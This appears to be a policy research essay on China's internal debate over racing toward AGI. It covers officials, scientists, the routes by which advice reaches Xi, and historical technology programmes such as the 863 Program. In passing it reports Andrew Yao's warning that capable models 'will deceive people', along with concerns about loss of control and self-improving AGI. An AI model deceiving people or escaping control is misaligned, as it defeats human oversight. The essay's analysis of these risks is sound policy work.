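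It is also hard to tell whether Chinese military writers favour a race or caution. They have for years discussed "intelligentised warfare" (智能化战争), in which algorithms find targets and help commanders decide faster than an enemy can. An army could want all of this without wanting AGI, since a system that picks out ships in satellite images doesn't need general abilities. Their published work is also little guide to what they advise in private. Zhu Qichao opens *AI Empowerment of National Security* with a line from a Party plenum and another from Xi's 2025 study session on AI, as any author on the subject might.

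### Voices of caution

Ding Xuexiang is the most important cautious voice because he chairs the science commission and sits on the Politburo Standing Committee. A plan for AGI would probably have to go through him before it reached Xi. His promise that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition" fits what he told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He warned that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would meet a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes this warning. MIRI is an American institute that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, and it collected such remarks to show that Beijing is willing to coordinate. Ding was also addressing foreigners, and a Chinese vice-premier would be unlikely to announce a race to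 them.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences goes much further than Ding. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and that year he also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. He later said a superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants".

Zeng also helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which dates from 2025 and is China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. Its other leaders include Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University. Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and has called for attention to existential risks. Xue complained in April 2026, on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders, that existing international agreements on AI are too fragmented.

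These scientists might not always help the cautious side. A leader could easily accept Ding's or Di's position and still doubt that AGI will come soon. But Zeng and Yao ask the leadership to take superintelligence seriously, and a leader who did so might decide that China should build it first. In the United States, some of the people most frightened of AGI founded companies to build it. The scientists could therefore convince Xi that superintelligence is a serious prospect, which is the hardest part of the hawks' case to make, but fail to persuade him to be cautious.

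Huang Tiejun shows how short that step can be. He chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, and has written about machines that surpass the human brain since 2015. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that he signed the same pause letter as Zeng, but said in 2025 that the right answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. Huang was still calling for safety work, and he has generally expected AGI only around 2045, but a hawk could agree with him that the answer to AI's dangers is not to make AI less capable.

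Company executives vary their message with the audience. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* reports that panel speakers from Tencent and the start-up Moonshot AI broadly agreed with Gong Ke, a Chinese AI policy scholar, that China is not treating AI as a race centred on AGI. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". The two statements don't strictly conflict, since a company can pursue AGI even if its country doesn't, but what Moonshot's president said at Davos is a poor guide to the company's own ambitions.

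### Chen Yixin and the fear for Party rule

Read on its own, the opening of Chen Yixin's essay of 13 September 2026 makes the minister of state security look like a leading hawk. He calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and, in the Chinese text published by Caixin, a 新赛道 for strategic rivalry among great powers. The term literally means "new racetrack", but Chinese businesspeople use it for any field in which companies compete. China Daily translated it as "battleground".

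A few paragraphs later Chen summarises Xi's views in eight points, which a minister could hardly avoid doing. In one sentence of the summary, Chen calls for China to use its system for mobilising the whole nation's resources and to emphasise applications. In the next, Chen makes security the "baseline requirement" (essay's opening translated in Cowhig, 2026).

Chen worries that a fake video of Xi could spread instantly and cause unrest, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party rule* (2026). He also worries that Chinese users feed sensitive material into foreign chatbots and that foreign spies use AI to gather data. He writes that some countries can already use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems and attack them, a fear that had grown that spring because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Catherine Thorbecke pointed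 out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen's essay does not mention human extinction.

Chen's fears lead to opposite policies. If foreign hackers and armies have better AI, China needs to catch up, and Chen does ask for more research on chips and software. But rumours, deepfakes and leaks get worse as more people use AI, and he notes that more than 500 million people in China already do. Most of the remedies China Daily reports are meant to limit these harms. They include a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, stronger security reviews, and laws that would cover research as well as applications. None of them is a proposal to build larger models or AGI.

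Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, presents the AI race as inseparable, for Beijing, from keeping the Party in control. If so, a security minister's support for a big push would depend on how the state ran it. He might prefer a few guarded laboratories with closed models to the many companies that now release their best models openly. Chen could then agree with the hawks about centralising AI research but disagree with both them and the AI Plus programme about how freely people may use the results. No document shows him taking that position, but it follows from the concerns he has published.

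He has had those worries for some time. In an earlier article for the same magazine, he warned of "AI-driven cognitive warfare" and named internet rumours as the most common hazard (Liu, *AI, data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure, state security chief warns*). In April 2026 he published a longer essay on national security, *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) highlighted its passage on military AI. But Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) shows that the technology contest was one of six kinds of threat in the essay, along with subversion, foreign coercion, separatism, terrorism and espionage. He therefore has many other uses for money and political attention.

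### How an argument reaches Xi

The best research on how China makes AI policy is a 2023 Carnegie Endowment paper by Matt Sheehan, which describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, an event in the outside world, such as the release of ChatGPT, creates a problem. Xi's priorities and the Party's ideology then determine how officials understand it. Scholars, companies and journalists argue about solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", and finally the ministries write the policy. In practice, proposals move back and forth between these layers.

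Seven months later, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) followed two sets of rules through the funnel. The first, on recommendation algorithms, began with the Party's alarm at Toutiao, a news app whose software chose which stories people read. In 2020 a magazine article about how delivery apps endangered their couriers caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had added protections for such workers. The second set covered AI-generated media, and Tencent persuaded officials to replace the word "deepfakes" with the blander "deep synthesis". Xi apparently did not shape these details. Sheehan concludes that Xi sets the direction on AI and acts as the final backstop.

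Xi does intervene closely when he cares enough about an issue. He gave comments on the plan to crack down on private tutoring, cancelled the stock-market listing of the finance company Ant Group, and tied himself to the zero-COVID policy. Sheehan says such interventions are recognisable by a hard line that ignores trade-offs, and he found no trace of this in the AI rules.

A big push toward AGI would look much more like zero-COVID than like the rules on algorithms. Ministries have the authority to write a labelling requirement but not to take chips away from Alibaba and Tencent. So the funnel suggests where Xi's options would come from, but it doesn't explain how he would decide. Other people would have drafted the proposals and phrased them in his vocabulary before he took up the question.

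Internal memos are probably the most important way to reach Xi, and the hardest to observe. Ministries, academies and think tanks send restricted reports upward, and a leader who likes one may write a comment on it (a 批示), which officials treat as an instruction. Dai Xu, an air force colonel known for his angry television appearances, told an audience in 2009 that he had written many such reports and supplied "internal reference material to the highest leaders" (quoted in Andrew Chubb's 2013 study for the Jamestown Foundation). His remark doesn't show that the leaders read them. A famous enough author can write to the leader directly, as four weapons scientists did with Deng Xiaoping in 1986.

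Think tanks do much of the drafting. For AI rules, Sheehan singles out the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which the industry ministry supervises, and an institute at Tsinghua University. He also names Xue Lan among the notable scholars, so at least one leader of the safety association has a record in policy debates. State security has its own channel, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* describes an analysis of the country's security framework by Chen Xiangyang, a researcher there. An institute under a ministry can presumably send up ideas more easily when the ministry likes them.

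A ministry can then turn the idea into a programme with a budget. The National Development and Reform Commission would probably have to be involved, since the leadership put it in charge of coordinating AI policy. Yin's ministry could take the matter to Ding's commission. The proposal has probably changed a good deal by this stage, because each body that must agree to it can ask for something in return.

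Scientists who lecture at the Politburo's study sessions get closer to Xi than almost any others. They can say little in the lecture that officials haven't already approved, but the months of preparation bring them into contact with the leaders' staff, and someone like Gao Wen gains authority from having briefed Xi.

Company founders have had more access since DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Yan Junjie of MiniMax and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot have both briefed Li Qiang, the premier, though officially on economic issues. Founders know better than any official what the next model is likely to do, but they also need chips, money and permission, so officials have reason to discount what they say. Founders can also lose official favour. ChinaTalk recalls that an earlier premier courted Jack Ma of Alibaba in 2013, but years later the state turned against his companies. Asia Society describes DeepSeek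 as now partly state-owned and expecting the state to underwrite its future, which might make officials more willing to listen to it but leave it less free to say unwelcome things.

Articles in Party journals usually come late in this process, and a minister doesn't need them to reach Xi. Chen's April essay appeared in Qiushi, the Party's main theory journal, and readers generally treat its articles as political guidance, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026). Sheehan finds that state media sometimes prepare readers for a coming policy and sometimes explain an existing one. An essay by Yin or Chen is therefore good evidence of what a minister may safely say to other officials, but weaker evidence of what he is telling Xi.

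### Do the hawks speak for anyone?

Outsiders have often claimed to see factions in Beijing on thin evidence, and they may be doing so again when they talk of AI hawks. For instance, Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief Notes* carried a report that allies of the former leaders Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao might be using their influence against Xi. By contrast, Wilson Center's *The Decline of Factions in the PLA* reports that generals with ties to a top officer are no more likely than average to be promoted, while ties to Xi do matter. If the same is true outside the army, joining an organised group that presses Xi to change course would be dangerous.

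Chubb's study is the most useful warning, because he asked whether China's best-known hawks were really hawks. In the years before 2013, officers such as Major General Luo Yuan, Dai Xu and Rear Admiral Zhang Zhaozhong regularly went on television to demand blockades or war. Some foreign analysts thought they spoke for a military faction that was pressuring the leadership, while others dismissed them as blowhards.

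Chubb examined the hawks' careers and their statements about their own work. They came from academies, intelligence and above all propaganda, and none was a senior commander of troops. Several held official appointments as "external propaganda experts". They also followed orders. When the army banned its staff from debating online in 2010, Luo immediately gave up his popular blogs. He said that the role of a "rational hawk" had to be "designed properly at the highest level", and compared hawks and doves to opera singers, some wearing friendly masks and others fierce ones.

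The second part of the study, the Jamestown Foundation's *Propaganda as Policy?*, explains what the performance may have achieved. During the 2012 standoff with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef, Luo appeared in the media almost daily and urged the government to send in the military. The Philippine ships eventually left, and China kept control without a fight. Chubb cautions that much more than Luo's remarks lay behind the decision. But the talk of war made compromise look impossible for Beijing, which strengthened its bargaining position. At home, the appearance of a hawkish faction gave angry nationalists someone inside the system to support.

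His conclusion is persuasive for these men but doesn't settle the matter for others. Officers who work in propaganda would claim to be following orders whether or not they were. A retired deputy commander complained that the pundits had interfered with high-level decisions, which suggests that someone took them seriously. If Dai's claim about internal reports is true, a man who performs in public can also advise privately. Chubb (2023) returns to the purpose of such campaigns in *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs*, considering whether they mobilise, threaten, divert or pacify.

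With AI, Chubb's suspicion applies at least as much to the doves. China presents itself abroad as the reasonable party that wants cooperation, so Ding's remarks at Davos are closer to what foreigners would like to hear than Gao's in People's Daily. Logogram makes a good case that the scientists aren't just saying what foreigners want to hear, since most of the remarks it collected were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. It suspects that some scientists are motivated by vanity, because talking about AI risk lets them join a global class of far-sighted thinkers.

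The objection about factions is therefore mostly right, but a hawkish view can still spread among officials who never coordinate and dislike each other. Nothing published shows that Yin, Gao and Di work together, and they don't even agree about AGI. Outsiders can establish what these people wrote, which posts they hold, and whether funding or rules followed. They can't see the memos, so there may be determined hawks in Beijing whose names have never appeared in public.

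### When hawks would prevail

Hawks would need access to Xi or to somebody he trusts, because only Xi can overrule the companies and ministries that would lose from a big push. It isn't clear that they have that access. Ding is an obstacle, and the founders mostly see Li Qiang. Gao has briefed Xi but may not be able to ask for another meeting.

They would also need a technical claim that Xi's advisers couldn't easily dismiss. Officials depend on outsiders for technical expertise. When the internet regulator's staff first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies had to use metaphors. A warning about an American breakthrough would be more convincing from a Chinese laboratory that had reproduced part of it than from a professor making a forecast. Demonstrations can change minds quickly. The investor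 Allen Zhu Xiaohu, who had called believers in AGI delusional, said after DeepSeek's success that it was "almost making me believe in AGI".

Ministries would back the hawks more readily if they gained budgets and authority from it. Yin's ministry could run a national programme, and the planning commission could build the data centres. But ministries with these interests also tend to spread money thinly, so hawks could easily win a bigger total and still not get their giant training run. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years. The planning commission and the science and industry ministries attended the launch, where the bank's chairman called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". ChinaTalk notes that the money also covers robots, low-flying aircraft, new materials and biomanufacturing.

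The Jamestown Foundation (2025) thinks the industry ministry and AI Plus have already written AGI into state programmes, so it would consider this dispute settled. If that is correct, hawks only have to expand existing programmes, which is much easier than starting new ones. But programmes that treat AGI as one aim among many also make it easy for officials to tell the hawks that AGI is already being dealt with.

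Fear of blame could help the hawks a great deal, but only once officials think they are more likely to be accused of falling behind than of wasting money. An official who assures Xi that AGI is decades away will look foolish, or worse, if an American company announces it next year, so supporting AGI work as a precaution is safer. At present, though, officials can also get into trouble for waste, and in January 2026 Xi told them not to rush in recklessly.

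Hawks would have the most influence if few people could contradict them, but so far many can. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, has said that today's best AI is "far from AGI", and Sheehan found the debate on AI rules unusually lively, partly because the questions were technical and ministries did not yet have entrenched positions. He contrasts this with public discussion of Taiwan, which is kept within extremely narrow limits. If the leadership came to treat frontier AI mainly as a matter of national security, scholars who doubt that AGI is near might keep quiet, and the hawks would gain influence without better arguments. Chen's essays encourage this shift, whatever he thinks of AGI, because they treat more of AI as a security matter.

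Xi's own leanings matter more than any of this, since officials shape their proposals to suit him. He favours self-reliance, national mobilisation and manufacturing, and zero-COVID showed that he will accept enormous hardship once committed to a policy. He also fears disorder, and at Shanghai's AI conference in July 2026 he called for constantly improved measures "to forestall loss of control". A clever hawk would therefore avoid Silicon Valley's language and present AGI as a further step in self-reliance that the Party could shut down if necessary. That argument would be more persuasive if the first benefits appeared in manufacturing.

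The Party's next congress, due in the second half of 2027, will probably make officials talk tougher about AI but commit to less. It starts a new five-year term for the top leadership, so ambitious officials have good reason to repeat Xi's phrases about winning the initiative in AI. They have much less reason to propose a huge gamble that he hasn't asked for and that would produce results only after the promotions are decided. Xi, too, may want to avoid an expensive upheaval among the country's most admired companies just before the congress. A shock from abroad could change these incentives within weeks. Otherwise the hawks will have a better chance after the congress, when the new leaders have their posts and Ding may no longer run the science commission.

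## How earlier Chinese technology pushes were decided

China's leaders have ordered big technology programmes before, often after alarming events abroad. Historians know much more about some of those decisions than anyone outside Beijing knows about AI policy today, so they offer a rare chance to see how advisers persuade leaders. But *A Place for One's Mat* (Kulacki and Lewis, 2009) points out that political authorities vetted the Chinese histories that supply most of the detail. Those histories are also more likely to describe an adviser's letter that changed policy than the many that presumably went unanswered.

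### The bomb and the first satellite

Mao Zedong decided to build nuclear weapons at a meeting of the Party's Secretariat on 15 January 1955. Du Xiangwan, a nuclear weapons scientist who wrote about the decision in 2019, says American threats during and after the Korean War had left China no choice. He cites a US policy paper of October 1953 that proposed treating nuclear weapons like any others in a war with China or the Soviet Union. He also cites President Eisenhower's remark that the United States would use small nuclear weapons in a Far Eastern war, but Eisenhower made it in March 1955, two months after Mao's decision. Du doesn't say who argued for the bomb or whether anyone argued against it.

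China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb 32 months later. The United States took 103 months to get from one to the other, by Du's count. He gives much of the credit for the programme's success to a special committee of the Party leadership, which could draw on the army, the ministries, the universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

China's first satellite took longer and went less smoothly. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Chinese scientists published articles on what satellites could do, and the academy held meetings on how to build one. Mao heard a paper on the subject in May 1958 and approved at once. He wanted a two-ton satellite, nothing like "that chicken egg of the Americans".

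During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous attempt to industrialise within fifteen years, officials competed to make impossible promises. At one meeting 43 of the academy's work units proposed 972 projects, and its leaders gave themselves fifteen months to reach orbit. A delegation went to Moscow for help, but a Soviet official advised it to forget about satellites. In January 1959 Deng Xiaoping, then the Party's general secretary, told the scientists to be realistic and start with small research rockets, and they fuelled an early one with a bicycle pump.

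The satellite became a real project only when the army had a missile that might carry it. Zhao Jiuzhang, a geophysicist at the academy, watched a missile test in October 1964. In December he gave Premier Zhou Enlai a written proposal to combine China's missile tests with a satellite launch. Qian Xuesen, an American-trained engineer and the leading figure in the missile programme, took a similar proposal to the defence science committee. Its director saw the military value because an American satellite had spotted China's preparations for its first nuclear test. The special committee put the satellite in the national plan in May 1965.

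China launched the satellite in April 1970. By then the Cultural Revolution had driven Zhao from his posts, and he had killed himself. His successor had removed most of the scientific instruments to save time, so the satellite could do little except play the opening bars of "The East Is Red".

Mao's enthusiastic 1958 order to build a satellite produced mostly promises. The more modest decision of 1965 put one in orbit within five years, mainly because China by then had missile technology to build on. If hawks persuaded Xi to order a big push toward AGI before China had enough chips, the result might resemble 1958, with every province and ministry announcing an AGI project.

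### The 863 Program

The 863 Program of 1986 is the closest precedent for what AI hawks would have to do, because its advocates won approval for it by pointing to a foreign programme.

The foreign programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", the shield against nuclear missiles that President Reagan proposed on 23 March 1983. Some Chinese scientists thought its real purpose was to advance American technology and the American economy. According to Kulacki and Lewis, experts in the upper levels of the bureaucracy split into two camps. One wanted China to respond with a high-technology programme, and the other thought a poor country should stick to modest projects that produced results sooner. They argued for almost three years without either side winning, so policy didn't change.

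Meanwhile the premier, Zhao Ziyang, had become convinced for largely non-military reasons that China needed such a programme. Gewirtz's *The Futurists of Beijing* traces his thinking to foreign futurists, especially the American writer Alvin Toffler, whose book *The Third Wave* predicted that an information age would replace the industrial one. In October 1983 Zhao told officials that a "New Technological Revolution" was coming and that China might skip some stages of industrialisation. He set up research groups to plan a response. Party conservatives attacked Toffler's ideas as un-Marxist, and the authorities banned the book for a time in 1984, but the planning continued.

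According to Kankan News, the electronics specialist Chen Fangyun visited the optics specialist Wang Daheng at home one night in February 1986, and they talked until morning. They agreed that China needed a plan quickly. With the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang and the space engineer Yang Jiachi, they wrote to Deng, by then China's most powerful leader. All four were veterans of the Mao-era weapons and space programmes.

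Their proposal was dated 3 March. According to Liu (2019), in *863计划* ("The 863 Program"), it argued that high technology was part of the contest for national power, that other countries would not sell China the best of it, and that a country that started late might never recover. The scientists asked only for what China could afford, but they didn't want to wait ten or fifteen years until it was richer. Their one-paragraph cover letter mentioned Star Wars.

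To avoid the ministries, Wang Daheng asked Zhang Hong, an old office mate who had married Deng's daughter, to pass on the letter. Deng had it within two days. On 5 March he wrote on it that the proposal was very important, that Zhao should take charge of consulting experts, and that they must decide without delay. Later official versions of this note omit Zhao, who fell from power in 1989 for opposing martial law. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* still credits only Deng, for his "strategic vision and resolution".

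Deng's approval started a debate that lasted seven months. Zhao gave the work to the head of the state science commission on 8 March and asked for a preliminary plan by August. Some experts wanted a military programme and others a civilian one, until Deng said on 6 April that the programme should serve both purposes, with civilian uses first. The State Council held seven meetings and consulted about 200 specialists. Zhao sent Deng a list of fifteen projects on 25 September. Deng approved it on 6 October, but still had Zhao's plan sent to the Party's general secretary, then to the influential elder Chen Yun, and then to the whole Politburo. The government announced the programme on 18 November.

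The budget was 10 billion yuan, for work the leaders expected to take about fifteen years. If the money was meant to last that long, it came to roughly 670 million yuan a year, or about a third of one percent of state spending in 1986. That is still more than three times what Wang Ganchang asked for, according to Xinmin Weekly (2019). When officials asked him how much the scientists needed, he hesitated for a long time and then suggested 200 million yuan a year. Kulacki and Lewis give his figure as just 10 million. Accounts of the programme make the budget sound miraculous partly by comparing the full sum with a single year's spending. Kulacki and Lewis compare it to half of China's annual defence budget, and Kankan News compares it to a twentieth of all state spending in 1986.

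A plan for an American missile shield prompted the programme, which covered seven fields, from energy to new materials. Nearly a third of the money went to biotechnology, an industry with no output in China as late as 1980, and about a quarter went to information technology.

The programme kept growing. The government gave it 15 billion yuan for 2001 to 2005 alone, according to CERNET's *High-tech sector to get cash injection* (2001). China's Ministry of Science and Technology reported that about 100,000 people worked on it in those years, and listed results such as new rice varieties, machine tools, and tunnelling machines at half the German price. The ministry was describing its own work, but these look like useful products. It also listed a few world firsts, including the first hybrid soybean and the first completed early-stage trial of an inactivated SARS vaccine.

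Crewed spaceflight, the most expensive idea within the programme, nearly failed. A space committee decided in 1987 to aim for a crewed space station, then spent years debating whether to build a capsule or a shuttle. The shuttle won one anonymous scoring exercise by 84 points to 83.69, but the committee later chose the capsule. Opponents said the money should go to people's basic needs. In 1991 a senior space official got a proposal to Deng's family, again through Zhang Hong, and an admiral wrote to the top leaders that the cost was bearable if spread over decades. Li Peng, the premier, reportedly said he couldn't call it a wise decision, but that it was one "that must be made". The Politburo Standing Committee approved the project in September 1992, more than six years after the scientists' letter, and critics tried to reopen the question as late as 1997.

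Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to Reagan. Kulacki and Lewis begin their account with his speech, while Gewirtz presents the programme as a continuation of Zhao's work and notes that the scientists' letter used Zhao's phrase, the "New Technological Revolution". The two accounts are compatible. Star Wars gave the scientists a reason for urgency, but it had been public for three years before they wrote. By then, the premier already agreed with them and had people ready to do the planning. Today's hawks can point to American AI companies as the scientists pointed to Star Wars, but no senior leader is known to be promoting AGI the way Zhao promoted high technology in general.

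### Weapons after Belgrade

In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. China immediately suspended military exchanges, arms control consultations and the human rights dialogue with Washington, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The bombing's effect on weapons policy lasted longer. In the South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a ‘wake-up’ call*, a commentator named Yue recalls how impressed the Chinese army was that the bombs had gone through several floors, some reaching the basement. Precision-guided weapons became a priority, as did air defence, including early-warning satellites, radar that could detect stealth aircraft, and better missiles.

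It is much less clear how this became a programme. The army presumably made the case itself, since it would receive the weapons, but there is no well-documented equivalent of the scientists' letter. It is also uncertain how much money President Jiang Zemin committed. The advocates probably needed less skill than in 1986, because the leaders already understood what American bombs might one day do to China.

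### The chip funds

China first made self-reliance in chips part of a national plan in 1986, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*, and revived the effort in 2014, when it set up a state investment vehicle known as the Big Fund. American sanctions on Huawei came years later, so they can't have started the push, but they made it much easier to defend. Export controls forced Huawei to delay a new phone and sell its Honor brand, and more than 4,350 chip companies started up in China in the first two months of 2021. The Big Fund's third round, in 2024, came to $47 billion.

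Scholars helped direct the effort. In 2019 a state science foundation paid six leading researchers and dozens of colleagues to study "chokepoint" technologies, which foreign governments could cut off. Some of China's highest officials read the resulting papers. One foreshadowed the creation of the Central Science and Technology Commission, which Ding Xuexiang now chairs. Unlike the four scientists of 1986, these researchers didn't need to go around the bureaucracy, because a state body had asked for their advice.

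The funds' record is mixed. Huawei has recovered and makes its own advanced chips, but the chipmaking machines that the industry ministry promoted as a breakthrough in 2024 were still well behind those of ASML, the Dutch market leader. There was also serious corruption, and in 2022 Party investigators opened cases against the head of the Big Fund, Ding Wenwu, and several other executives who had handled its money. Yet two years later the leadership put in its largest sum. Once leaders are convinced that they need a technology, they may keep funding it even if a scandal ends its managers' careers.

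### The AI plan of 2017

A popular story traces China's national AI plan to the board game Go. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017, and the State Council issued the plan that July. Axios (2017) called this China's "Sputnik moment".

The evidence that AlphaGo's defeats of top Go players shaped China's AI plan is thin for such a popular story. Axios and Quartz both drew on the New York Times, which had spoken to two unnamed professors who had advised the government. They said the defeats played a role in the plan's ambitions, which is a credible but modest claim. Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have caused the plan, since experts from across the bureaucracy had to draft it. The Obama White House had also published a 58-page paper on AI about nine months before the plan. That paper may well have influenced the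 drafters, given how closely Chinese planners follow American documents, but the main evidence is that it came first.

When the plan appeared, its translators at DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* disagreed about what it was. One view was that it was ordinary central planning and "not a moonshot". Another was that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters, and a third was that it might lead to China overtaking the United States.

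The government's later spending supports the first view. The $300 million "AI megaproject" funded dozens of small projects, and ChinaTalk notes that none of them was a giant computing cluster. Officials at the time were mostly interested in face recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. China became one of the two leading AI powers, but much of the credit belongs to companies. In 2018, Triolo and Goodrich described the bureaucracy as only "lurching into motion" behind the companies.

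### Advances that China did not answer

| Push | Foreign event | Who argued for it, and how | Commitment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1955 | US nuclear threats | Unclear; Mao decided at a Secretariat meeting | Top national priority | Atomic bomb 1964, hydrogen bomb 1967 |
| Satellite, 1958 and 1965 | Sputnik | Scientists, through the academy and Zhou Enlai | Mao's order, then a place in the national plan | A simple satellite in 1970 |
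| 863 Program, 1986 | Strategic Defense Initiative | Four scientists, through Deng's son-in-law | 10 billion yuan, probably over about 15 years | Broad research; first astronaut in 2003 |
| Weapons after 1999 | Belgrade bombing | Probably the army | Uncertain | Priority for precision weapons and air defence |
| Chip funds, from 2014 | US sanctions, but only later | Officials, then "chokepoint" scholars | $47 billion in the third round | Partial self-reliance, corruption |
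| AI plan, 2017 | AlphaGo, US reports | Experts across the bureaucracy | About $300 million for the megaproject | Small projects; companies led |

The table includes only cases where a programme followed a foreign shock, which makes it look as if China always responds this way. A fair test would also include foreign advances that China ignored, or responded to and then gave up on.

Human spaceflight is the best example. The Soviet Union put a man in orbit in 1961, and the United States landed two men on the moon in 1969. China began planning its own flight in 1966, and Mao approved the selection of astronauts in July 1970. The air force chose twenty pilots from 1,840. In September 1971 the defence minister, Lin Biao, who had close ties to the air force, died while apparently fleeing to the Soviet Union. Mao disbanded the astronaut corps soon afterwards, saying that China should take care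 of affairs on earth first. An official who sought funding recalled that the country was broke and that even Qian Xuesen didn't dare ask the premier for more money.

Qian hadn't given up, and in 1977 and 1978 he asked the head of the space medicine institute to support a crash programme that would put someone in space by 1985. But in August 1978 Deng cancelled the whole effort. He said China "should not participate in the space race" and should concentrate on satellites with practical uses. The first Chinese astronaut flew in 2003, 42 years after the first Soviet one.

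This failed push had most of the advantages of the successful ones, including a rival's major achievement, a famous scientist's support and, for a time, the leader's signed approval. It lacked money, political stability and an obvious use. Deng was willing to back technology, as he showed eight years later, but he didn't think China had to do something just because the superpowers had done it.

There are smaller examples too. In 1999, American stealth bombers flew from the United States to bomb Belgrade. A quarter of a century later, China was still developing its first intercontinental bomber. ChinaTalk found no whole-nation effort to build AGI in China more than two years after ChatGPT's release, even though Xi often praises the spirit of the bomb and satellite programmes.

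Foreign shocks are therefore poor predictors of Chinese programmes. The delays also varied, from seven months between Sputnik and Mao's order to three years between Reagan's speech and the scientists' letter. A shock seems to help people who already want a programme, as long as the leader sees a use for it and the country can pay for it.

Kulacki and Lewis give another reason to doubt that these were races. Chinese space engineers explained their work with the phrase 一席之地, "a place for one's mat", or roughly a seat at the table. A country can take a seat at any time, even after others have theirs, so it doesn't need to come first. They think the fear of falling behind moved China's leaders far more than the hope of prestige. *China Takes Another Step Forward in Space*, a briefing from the Union of Concerned Scientists, similarly calls Chinese space policy "reactive, not proactive".

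If AI policy works the same way, Xi could be content to stay a few months behind the Americans, as long as the gap didn't grow. But the explanation comes from a single field under earlier leaders, and Kulacki and Lewis are reluctant to generalise from it. Not all the participants talked about clubs, either. Feigenbaum reports in *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003) that Qian told colleagues in 1987 to prepare for a century of "intellectual warfare".

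### What carries over to AI

The advocates in 1986 argued that Star Wars would produce technologies China couldn't buy, even if the missile shield itself failed, so they never had to show that it would work. AI hawks could use the same argument without convincing anyone that AGI is near. That would be much easier, but it would probably lead to a different programme. Officials who fear American technology in general will want chips, robots, software and biotechnology, as the planners did in 1986. They would have no reason to put most of the country's best chips into a few models unless they also believed in AGI.

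Zhao Ziyang told scientists in April 1986 that the bomb had been easier to organise because in Mao's time "everyone could just focus on the two bombs". The 863 Program had to support many new technologies because nobody knew which would matter most. AGI falls somewhere between these two cases. Its definition is vague and Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach it, which favours spreading the money. But if the leaders became convinced that bigger models were the way, building the largest possible computing cluster would give them a target almost as clear as a bomb.

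China also had the advantage of following others. When Mao chose to build the bomb, it had existed for almost ten years, and other countries had also launched satellites and astronauts before China did. These precedents suggest that China would make its greatest effort after an American company had built AGI, when officials could no longer say it was impossible. That might be too late if the first AGI could quickly improve itself. Hawks would need Xi to act on a forecast, which none of the successful programmes required to the same degree.

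The largest difference is who employs the talent. Mao's weapons scientists worked for the state, and Du recalls that when the Party transferred them to the nuclear programme, they answered that they would give their lives to the country. The best AI researchers work for competing companies that could try to hire them away. These companies also have their own money. In early 2025, Alibaba alone promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan on computing over three years, so a grant on the scale of the 863 Program would add little.

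A programme like the one in 1986 would therefore not be enough. The four scientists wanted money for research that otherwise wouldn't happen, which took a small part of the state budget and nothing from anyone else. AI hawks would be asking Xi to take chips and people away from companies. The chip funds are a gentler model, in which the state invests in companies and leaves them to do the work. But this tends to increase the number of companies, when an emergency programme would need fewer.

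Private ownership also changes who could write a similar letter to Xi. Deng could trust four elderly weapons scientists partly because they had served the state for decades and asked for little. Company founders, the nearest equivalent today, have too much to gain or lose for Xi to trust them in the same way.

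## Why fear of a race can produce one

Two countries can end up in an arms race that neither wanted. The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave what is still the standard explanation in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*. No world government protects states from each other, so each has to look after itself, and much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that states with compatible goals can in this way end up competing and even fighting. Xi could therefore join a race to AGI without wanting to dominate the world, if he thought the Americans had left him no choice.

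In an invented example, Washington fears that Chinese AI will find flaws in American power grids and weapons, so it cuts off China's supply of advanced chips, much as the real export controls do. Officials in Beijing think the Americans want to keep China weak, so they move their scarce chips into a few guarded data centres and stop publishing their best models. Each government thinks it is protecting itself. But American analysts now have no new Chinese models to study, only satellite photographs of a large data centre, and they conclude that China has started a secret race to AGI. Washington then starts its own emergency programme, and the hawks in Beijing can say it shows they were right.

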